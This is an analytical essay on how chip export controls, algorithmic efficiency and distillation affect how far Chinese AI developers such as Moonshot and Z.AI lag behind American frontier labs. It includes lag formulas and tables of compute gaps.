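Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one, makes the lag shorter than a developer's own compute would allow. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic has linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. McGuire says K3 often identifies itself as Claude. Nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's ability came from such data. If the share is large, the measured lag understates how far a chip shortage would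 set back a developer without access to American models' answers.

### What Moonshot and Z.AI expect to lose

Several Chinese companies have said that the November 2026 American rule on rented chips will slow them down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China now had less advanced compute and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Executives may like to blame foreign rules for delays, but they also have reason not to alarm shareholders.

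Reuters reported on 26 November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to compute abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's K3.

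At the old pace, K4 would have followed K3 in about January 2027. A twelve-month interval would move it to the middle of the year. If K4 then had only the abilities Moonshot had planned for January, and would otherwise have been as far behind as K3, its lag would be

*5 months + 6 months = 11 months*

If later models also took twice as long without being any better, each would add another six months to the lag. Moonshot could use the extra time to improve the model, and the lag would then grow less. China's lag also depends on its best model, whoever makes it. Alibaba, for instance, released its Qwen4-Max in November. But the delay could be serious for Moonshot itself. If it needs K4 to match Mythos Preview, it will do so 14 or 15 months after Anthropic announced that model, rather than the nine months its earlier trend implied.

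The forecast assumes a complete loss of foreign compute, but the rule requires a licence only above the equivalent of about 750 H100s per data centre, according to Cornelißen. Renting below that limit would not replace what Moonshot has lost. Judging by arithmetic speed, 750 H100s would take more than two years to complete a K3-sized training run, which Cunningham estimates 50,000 GB300s could finish in five days. Constantin reports that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

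Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and one person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of that first delay. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

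| Stage of the GLM-5.5 delay | Cause given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From November to the end of December | Safeguards against distillation, in part | Has begun |
| From the end of December to early 2027 or later | Restrictions on rented chips | Forecast |

The safeguards may account for about a month of delay and the restrictions for up to three months, possibly more. This division is rough because the person called the safeguards only a partial cause, so an existing chip shortage may also have contributed to the first delay. Z.AI has also switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Constantin describes Moonshot as more exposed than Z.AI because it trains on rented chips abroad.

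Only the delay due to chips clearly belongs in the penalty for staying outside a coalition, because OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably go on protecting their models from copying by Chinese competitors even if China joined. But the lack of chips and the safeguards against copying probably reinforce each other. A developer that cannot train on the answers of another company's models has to produce and check more training data itself, which takes compute. Effective safeguards would therefore increase what China loses by going without chips.

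### Costs that a release date hides

A developer short of compute can keep to its schedule by releasing a smaller model. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, Z.AI lost little by waiting for GLM-5.5. Otherwise, it released a new GLM in the month it had planned, but customers got a weaker model than they would have had.

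A laboratory can also protect its final training run by cancelling experiments. As Cunningham noted, the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute that a new model requires. Cutting the rest does little harm to a nearly finished model but leaves researchers with fewer tested ideas for the next one. The current lag may therefore reflect the compute that Chinese laboratories had a year or more ago.

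Test scores are a poor guide to how many people can use a model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s and allowed it up to a million tokens, weighted by cost, for each of the hardest programming and hacking tasks. DeepSeek has few such chips to serve its own customers. A country with a sixth of its rival's compute can answer only about a sixth as many requests with equally demanding models, so its companies must limit use, raise prices or make customers wait.

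Efficient models lessen this problem. V4 cost less to run than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. K3 seems to have less of an advantage. McGuire reports that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, more than the price of some versions of the leading American models. Scaling01 finds that K3 generally reasons less efficiently than American models, so it uses more compute for an answer of the same quality and probably takes longer.

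A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improve each month. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose trained values anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by eight ECI points over the same period. (Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and most leading American ones are closed.) At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, not four, so the frontier seems to have moved faster than that in 2026. China could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grew.

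### Whether four years of controls have slowed China

Many observers conclude from the short lag that the controls have failed. According to DW, China has gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind, despite the restrictions. After K3 came out, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". If chips were decisive, the lag should have grown as American companies built ever larger clusters, but K3's lag of about five months is near the bottom of the range since 2023.

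Epoch AI's figures on training compute support this view. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model and Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴, about a hundredth as many. Grok 4 scored 147.4 and Qwen3 scored 145.3, a difference equal to less than two months of progress at the usual rate. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips unusually badly, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with less than a seventh of the compute. Even so, the size of the final training run does not determine a model's score.

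Unrestricted access to chips also doesn't guarantee good models. The French company Mistral could buy whatever Nvidia chips it could afford, but its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, lower than DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January. Money, skilled researchers and experience must therefore explain part of any country's lag. China might still trail the United States by some months even if it joined a coalition and could buy all the chips it wanted.

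Chinese developers were never cut off, which weakens the case against controls. In ChinaTalk's central estimate, smuggled and rented chips provided slightly more than half of China's compute, and lawful imports another sixth. McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories. He concludes that China has stayed six to eight months behind only by relying more on American technology. McGuire has a stake in this conclusion because he wants Washington to cut off that compute, but The Information's report on K3 also points to Nvidia chips outside China.

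The record since 2022 is thus good evidence about controls with large gaps, but not about full exclusion. If a coalition's embargo leaked as badly as US controls have, its target might fall no further behind than China is now. If the embargo held, Moonshot's forecast suggests that a leading developer could fall behind by an extra six months or more, at least until it found other chips.

The 2027 releases should be a better test, although Washington and the American laboratories tightened their restrictions at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as threats to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Moonshot and Z.AI face similar safeguards against distillation, but Moonshot depends more on rented chips. If Moonshot's K4 is delayed much longer than Z.AI's GLM-5.5, the loss of chips will be the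 more likely cause, but if the delays are about the same, the safeguards may have mattered more.

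## How algorithmic efficiency changes the handicap

A shortage of chips need not keep a capability out of reach for long, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware and better methods both contributed to that fall. But developers with the most chips use better methods too, so an excluded state may eventually match the leader's current capabilities without ever catching up.

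### Catching up with a fixed target and with a moving one

Effective compute measures chips and methods together:

*effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × compute*

If training methods become six times as efficient in a year, a training run can match one that used six times as much compute the year before.

Suppose that a laboratory in the coalition trains a model today, and that an excluded state has *R* times less compute and never gets any more. If efficiency rises by a factor of *a* each year, the state's effective compute grows by a factor of *aᵗ* in *t* years. It can match today's model once *aᵗ* equals *R*. With ln as the natural logarithm, the number of years this takes is

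*t = ln R ÷ ln a*

In practice the laboratory will go on to train larger models, and the excluded state will probably find more chips. Suppose instead that training compute grows by a factor of *c* each year on both sides, and that both sides' methods improve equally. Each side's effective compute then grows by a factor of *a × c* a year, and the excluded state is always where the leader was some fixed time ago:

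*lag = ln R ÷ (ln a + ln c)*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that *a* is about 6. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, which fits a value of 4.2 for *c*. The table's 8 to 1 gap is within the range of published comparisons between the United States and China, and its 25 to 1 gap is close to Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly output.

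| Compute gap | Time to match a fixed capability | Lag behind a moving frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 25 to 1 | 22 months | 12 months |

The lag is shorter when the frontier moves because the second formula lets the excluded state's compute grow 4.2-fold every year, while the first holds it constant.

With these values, effective compute grows about 25-fold a year (6 × 4.2), so a 25-fold gap equals a lag of one year. Each doubling of the gap adds only 2.6 months to the lag. If strict enforcement widened the gap from sixfold to 12-fold, as Rhodium Group projects for 2027, the lag would grow from about seven months to about nine. Epoch AI has also measured an average lag of seven months for China, but the match is partly luck, since distillation and differences in skill also affect the measured lag.

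### Why the lag can shrink while the gap stays the same

Faster progress raises *a* or *c* and so shortens the lag in months. It does nothing to the ratio between the two sides' effective compute, which stays at *R*. What that ratio means for the models depends on how capability rises with compute. Ho and colleagues find that it rises roughly with the logarithm, so the difference in capability is

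*capability gap = k × ln R*

where *k* is about 0.168 on the study's own scale. Neither *a* nor *c* appears in this formula. A 25-fold gap comes to 0.54 units, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. An 8-fold gap comes to 0.35 units, the difference between o1-mini and o3.

Recent progress in AI shows how misleading the lag can be. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that. A 25-fold gap in compute would have meant a lag of 18 months at the earlier pace and nine months at the later one. A government watching only the lag would have concluded that the excluded state had closed half the gap in capability, even though that gap had not changed.

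This may be happening again. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If both sides sped up that much, a 12-month lag would shrink to six months.

### How researchers estimate the rate

It is hard to measure how fast methods improve because developers have increased their compute over the same years. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use a simple equation to separate the two:

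*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *b* stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. They first looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family only the compute varies, so the differences in capability give *k*. Three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Using the average *k*, Ho and colleagues then worked out *b* for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. In terms of compute, that is a yearly saving of

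*e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6*

The estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on the model family. It is a factor of 5 and 4 for the first two generations of Llama, but 20 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. Their central estimate rises to 9 when they follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. That figure may fit an excluded state better, since a developer short of chips has a strong incentive to use the most efficient methods available.

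Older data show slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. For image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute at the time, and estimates that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of this result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient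 methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

That objection is stronger for the moving frontier than for a fixed target. When a leader reaches some level wastefully, a follower can soon match it with far fewer chips, but this doesn't show that the best methods are improving 60-fold a year.

The low estimate comes from experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments suggest that the two gains roughly multiply, which would make training 1.9 times as efficient each year.

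The largest runs in these experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of what a frontier model might need. Patel and Han think better model design helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which small runs cannot show. But careful data filtering may help large models less than small ones. The experiments also cover only pre-training, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from the stages after it.

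The table shows how much these differences matter for a state with 25 times less compute than the leader, if *c* is 4.2.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly efficiency factor | Months to match a fixed capability | Months behind a moving frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 61 | 19 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 39 | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16 | 14 | 9 |
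| MIRI, high estimate | 60 | 9 | 7 |

Matching a fixed capability could take anywhere from nine months to five years. The lag behind the frontier varies much less because it also depends on the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that almost all the evidence suggests fast progress, perhaps tenfold a year or more, but that the estimates depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

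One of those assumptions is that methods improve steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design. The next big saving might therefore reach an excluded state next month or only after a long wait. Another assumption is that both sides gain equally. This may be wrong, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

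### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

In December 2026 Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The record, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides some rare direct evidence about compute at the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories use this measure to limit their pace.

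Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capability in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan concluded training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

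Some of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from feedback on its answers. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. But the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) points out that Anthropic has not said how much each new method contributed. Anthropic also has a stake in this evidence, because since June it has wanted regulators to lower the 10²⁶ threshold at which their rules apply.

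The disclosure makes 4.2 look too high for *c*, at least at Anthropic. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If frontier training runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since then, they would have passed 10²⁷ by late 2026. A frontier model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ implies growth of at most about 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is rough because it compares one company's model with another's.

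Anthropic's strongest models may also have used more compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the methods of late 2026 could produce an equally good model with 10²⁶.

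Lower growth in compute doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year over the whole period Ho and colleagues studied, which implies that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. If compute contributed less of that growth, better methods must have contributed more. The next table keeps the total at 25-fold and divides it between compute and methods in three ways.

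| Yearly growth in training compute (*c*) | Efficiency factor this implies (*a*) | Months to match a fixed capability, 8 to 1 and 25 to 1 | Months behind the frontier, 8 to 1 and 25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 6 | 14 and 22 | 8 and 12 |
| 1.9 | 13 | 10 and 15 | 8 and 12 |
| 1 (no growth) | 25 | 8 and 12 | 8 and 12 |

Under the original assumptions, better methods account for 56 percent of progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 percent, and the table's middle row corresponds to 80 percent. If Kaplan is right, an excluded state stays about as far behind the frontier as before but can match any fixed capability sooner, because how soon it can do so depends only on methods.

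机器之心 reports that Kaplan takes even the bottom row seriously. A developer might stay at the frontier with runs of no more than 10²⁶ operations, even without limiting its own pace. China could already carry out such a run. Meituan's run was a tenth that size, and ten times the chips it used would be about 7 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's count.

A chip embargo would then no longer prevent the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. This suggests that *R* in the lag formulas should compare all the compute each side can devote to development, not just the compute used in its largest training run.

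### Wider access and a lasting lead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less each year. The performance effect lets each developer get better performance for the same spending. To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, none of whom can at first build a model with some useful capability. As efficiency rises, the large company builds such a model first, followed by the smaller company and finally the individual, by which time the large company's models can do much more.

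In this paper, efficiency includes the price of hardware as well as methods. AI chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two years, but an excluded state benefits only through domestic or smuggled chips. The basic model also holds each developer's spending constant, but the biggest investors have raised theirs fastest, which widens the gap and lengthens the lag.

The access effect gradually removes any loss that comes from lacking a particular capability. A company that needs a model to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands loses something while it waits, but once it has a good enough model, a better one adds little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better digit reader. In uses like these, the excluded state eventually catches up, and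 it loses only what it missed in the months before.

Losses that depend on rank do not fade in this way. Pilz and colleagues cite automated trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A state with 25 times less compute would stay 0.54 units behind however quickly both sides improved. Early leaders may also keep customers after rivals match their models, for instance by building a model into software that people already use and would find hard to leave.

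Each new capability gives the leader a temporary monopoly that lasts as long as the lag. Faster progress shortens each monopoly but also makes new ones more frequent, so the leader has about as many capabilities to itself at any given time as before. An excluded state therefore eventually gets each capability but always lacks the newest ones.

A shortage of chips for running models fades more slowly than a shortage of chips for training them, if the available estimates are right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that better methods reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given quality by a factor of about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a state with 25 times less compute than the leader would need 33 months to answer as many requests as the leader can answer today at the same quality, and a state with 8 times less would need 21 months. That would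 be enough for a task with limited demand, such as translating a government's documents, but not for work such as scientific research, where every additional copy of a model is useful and the leader would by then be running many more copies too.

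## Whether an excluded state shares in the efficiency gains

A state with 1/25 of the leader's compute stays about 12 months behind only if both sides' methods improve at the same speed. The excluded state may gain less, because some methods work best on large clusters and because finding new ones takes experiments, which need compute. But it can also copy the leader's methods, and a shortage of chips may push its researchers to look harder for ways to use less compute.

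### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to the transformer. An earlier study had estimated that matching a given language model took 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues began by removing known improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but all the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, far short of the 22,000 in the earlier estimate.

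The researchers then trained models of different sizes using either the transformer or the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these trends gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute budgets, and an early version of it a 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets.

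A second change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, also helped large runs more than small ones. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Those gains total a factor of 3,360 at 2023 budgets, but a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only a factor of 20 over the same decade.

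These results give a rough idea of what a similar discovery would do to an excluded state. When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. A state with 25 times less compute than the leader would therefore gain less by a factor of

*25^(ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1) ≈ 3*

Once both sides had adopted the new method, a 25-fold gap in chips would amount to a 75-fold gap in effective compute. The transformer will not widen the gap again, since Chinese developers already use it. The lag figures already include its effect, because Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute using only transformer models.

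The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published guidance on training large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might shrink the transformer's advantage. Their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

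Some improvements help models of any size. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that a combination of these made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient. Methods that they expected to help only at large scale made the smallest models worse and made little net difference to larger ones. They included dividing a model into experts among these methods, with the greatest benefits in training runs of more than 10²³ operations. Meituan's run on Chinese chips was about a hundred times that size, so China can already use such methods. A small state without large clusters would lose much more of the efficiency gains.

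### Compute for experiments

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. A developer short of chips may therefore overlook the most valuable ideas. Experiments already use much of developers' compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before selling shares.

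| Company | Period | Spending on compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs | Left for experiments and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

OpenAI had 24 times as much compute as Z.AI, and 41 times as much as MiniMax, for running experiments, generating training data and training models that were never released. Export controls explain only part of this difference, because the two Chinese companies also had far less money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025.

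An excluded state might make up for missing experiments by hiring more researchers, who could choose and design each experiment more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected 27 years' worth of company data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers:

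*ln(research compute ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant*

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is above 1, researchers can replace compute fairly easily. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from this equation. A second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments (those close to the size of a company's best models), gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price of an operation fell steeply over the decade while companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests they were replacing people with cheap chips. But their best models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies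 that spend a growing share on something whose relative price is rising probably can't do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. The first falls from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. Both estimates assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The second uses this ratio to calculate the number of experiments, so it assumes that the number never changed. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI imply that it spent nine times as much on research as on final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

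Whitfill and Wu have since helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of how AI speeds up AI research. It calls the earlier findings inconclusive and proposes that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

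Evidence also suggests that many algorithmic improvements can be developed with few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s. Training the first transformers took eight Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016, and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

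That conclusion is too strong for a state that has to find its own methods. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that such work uses a lot of compute. The improvements also vary enormously in value, so half of the list may account for much less than half of the gains. The number of operations needed to find a new improvement rose about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that a typical one will require about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Even a medium-sized Chinese laboratory could manage that. A chip shortage probably limits an excluded state's ability to test ideas at scale more than its researchers' ability to come up with them.

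Researchers may also learn to do more with each experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions better predictions from small tests, cheaper experiments and approaches that need less compute. The leader could use all of these too.

### Papers, staff and open models

An excluded state need not discover everything itself. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other laboratories had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The essay also describes how a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that a result is possible can be enough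 to make rivals concentrate on achieving it.

Copying still takes time and chips. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months to train a model with it. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies that copy should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits this idea, but it drops to about 12 percent without the company's video models, and Z.AI's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's share.

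*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of the progress spreads between developers. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effects of compute, of methods that everyone adopts, and of advantages particular to one developer. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold. Shared methods and developers' own advantages each accounted for roughly a factor of seven.

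Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. This seems to contradict Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. But the best model in the Mertens data was GPT-4.5, a very large model, and the data end before OpenAI released the more capable o3. The Mertens result on shared methods may also be out of date if companies have become more secretive since.

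Methods spread in both directions through staff moves and open models. Researchers leave leading laboratories for smaller ones, but the best-funded companies can also hire researchers away. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese developers use American open models extensively, while American researchers use Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

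A coalition could restrict this exchange, but its members would also lose from doing so, because American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its models. If members stopped publishing while China continued, the coalition would learn more new methods from China than China would learn from it.

### Distillation and the accusation against Moonshot

Distillation transfers some of a finished model's abilities to another model, so the follower can skip part of the training that produced them. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, although the evidence is patchy. The savings are much larger on some narrow tests, such as school mathematics, than on tests that require wide knowledge. Distilled models also tend to lose ability as they get smaller, and developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to achieve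 strong reasoning.

A threefold saving would reduce a 25-fold compute gap to the equivalent of about 8-fold. Under the earlier assumptions, this would cut the lag from 12 months to eight. But distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, because it requires an existing stronger model.

On 22 July 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3. He alleged that the company had switched between methods of accessing American models to avoid detection. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a news report, he published no evidence. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that sanctions were possible.

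A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had become public only on 1 July, two weeks before K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Two weeks would be far too short to train K3 from scratch, but it would be less of an obstacle to using Fable's answers late in training. The reply also does not cover older Claude models. Epoch AI notes that by April 2026 Anthropic had itself accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. That accusation does not show how much Claude's answers contributed to K3.

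Officials and developers disagree about how important distillation has been for China as a whole. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). None of the three gave a figure, and each side has an interest in its own explanation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Much of that use aims to make small models cheap to run rather than to match the frontier.

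American companies are now making distillation harder, and The Business Times links part of the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to their safeguards. If the safeguards eliminated a threefold saving, the four months of lag that distillation had hidden would reappear. The companies could go further by offering their strongest models only to selected customers or keeping them for internal use. Chinese developers would then have to distill weaker models. They would keep the abilities they had already transferred, so the loss would mainly affect later models.

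### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovated because it was short of chips. It trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on faster H100s to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues. DeepSeek divided V3 into experts, compressed the information the model keeps about earlier text, and did much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip restrictions can slow such progress but cannot stop it.

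The elevenfold difference overstates DeepSeek's skill, because Llama 3.1 was probably inefficient for its time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do on average, while Microsoft, which faces no export controls, uses it 60 times as efficiently. Many of DeepSeek's methods came from elsewhere. Google researchers had developed large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and Barnett credits DeepSeek with only five of the 17 improvements he catalogued for V3. The true share may be lower, since developers tend to cite their own work.

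Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them cheaply after the October 2022 controls. Chinese developers also made more copies of public language-model projects to build on around major American policy announcements. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers.

This evidence shows an association, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that it proves causation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than two months after the first controls, and changed the direction of AI research everywhere. Comparing Chinese with American developers removes some of that effect. But Chinese developers had other reasons to choose open models, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and Beijing had promoted open-source software for years.

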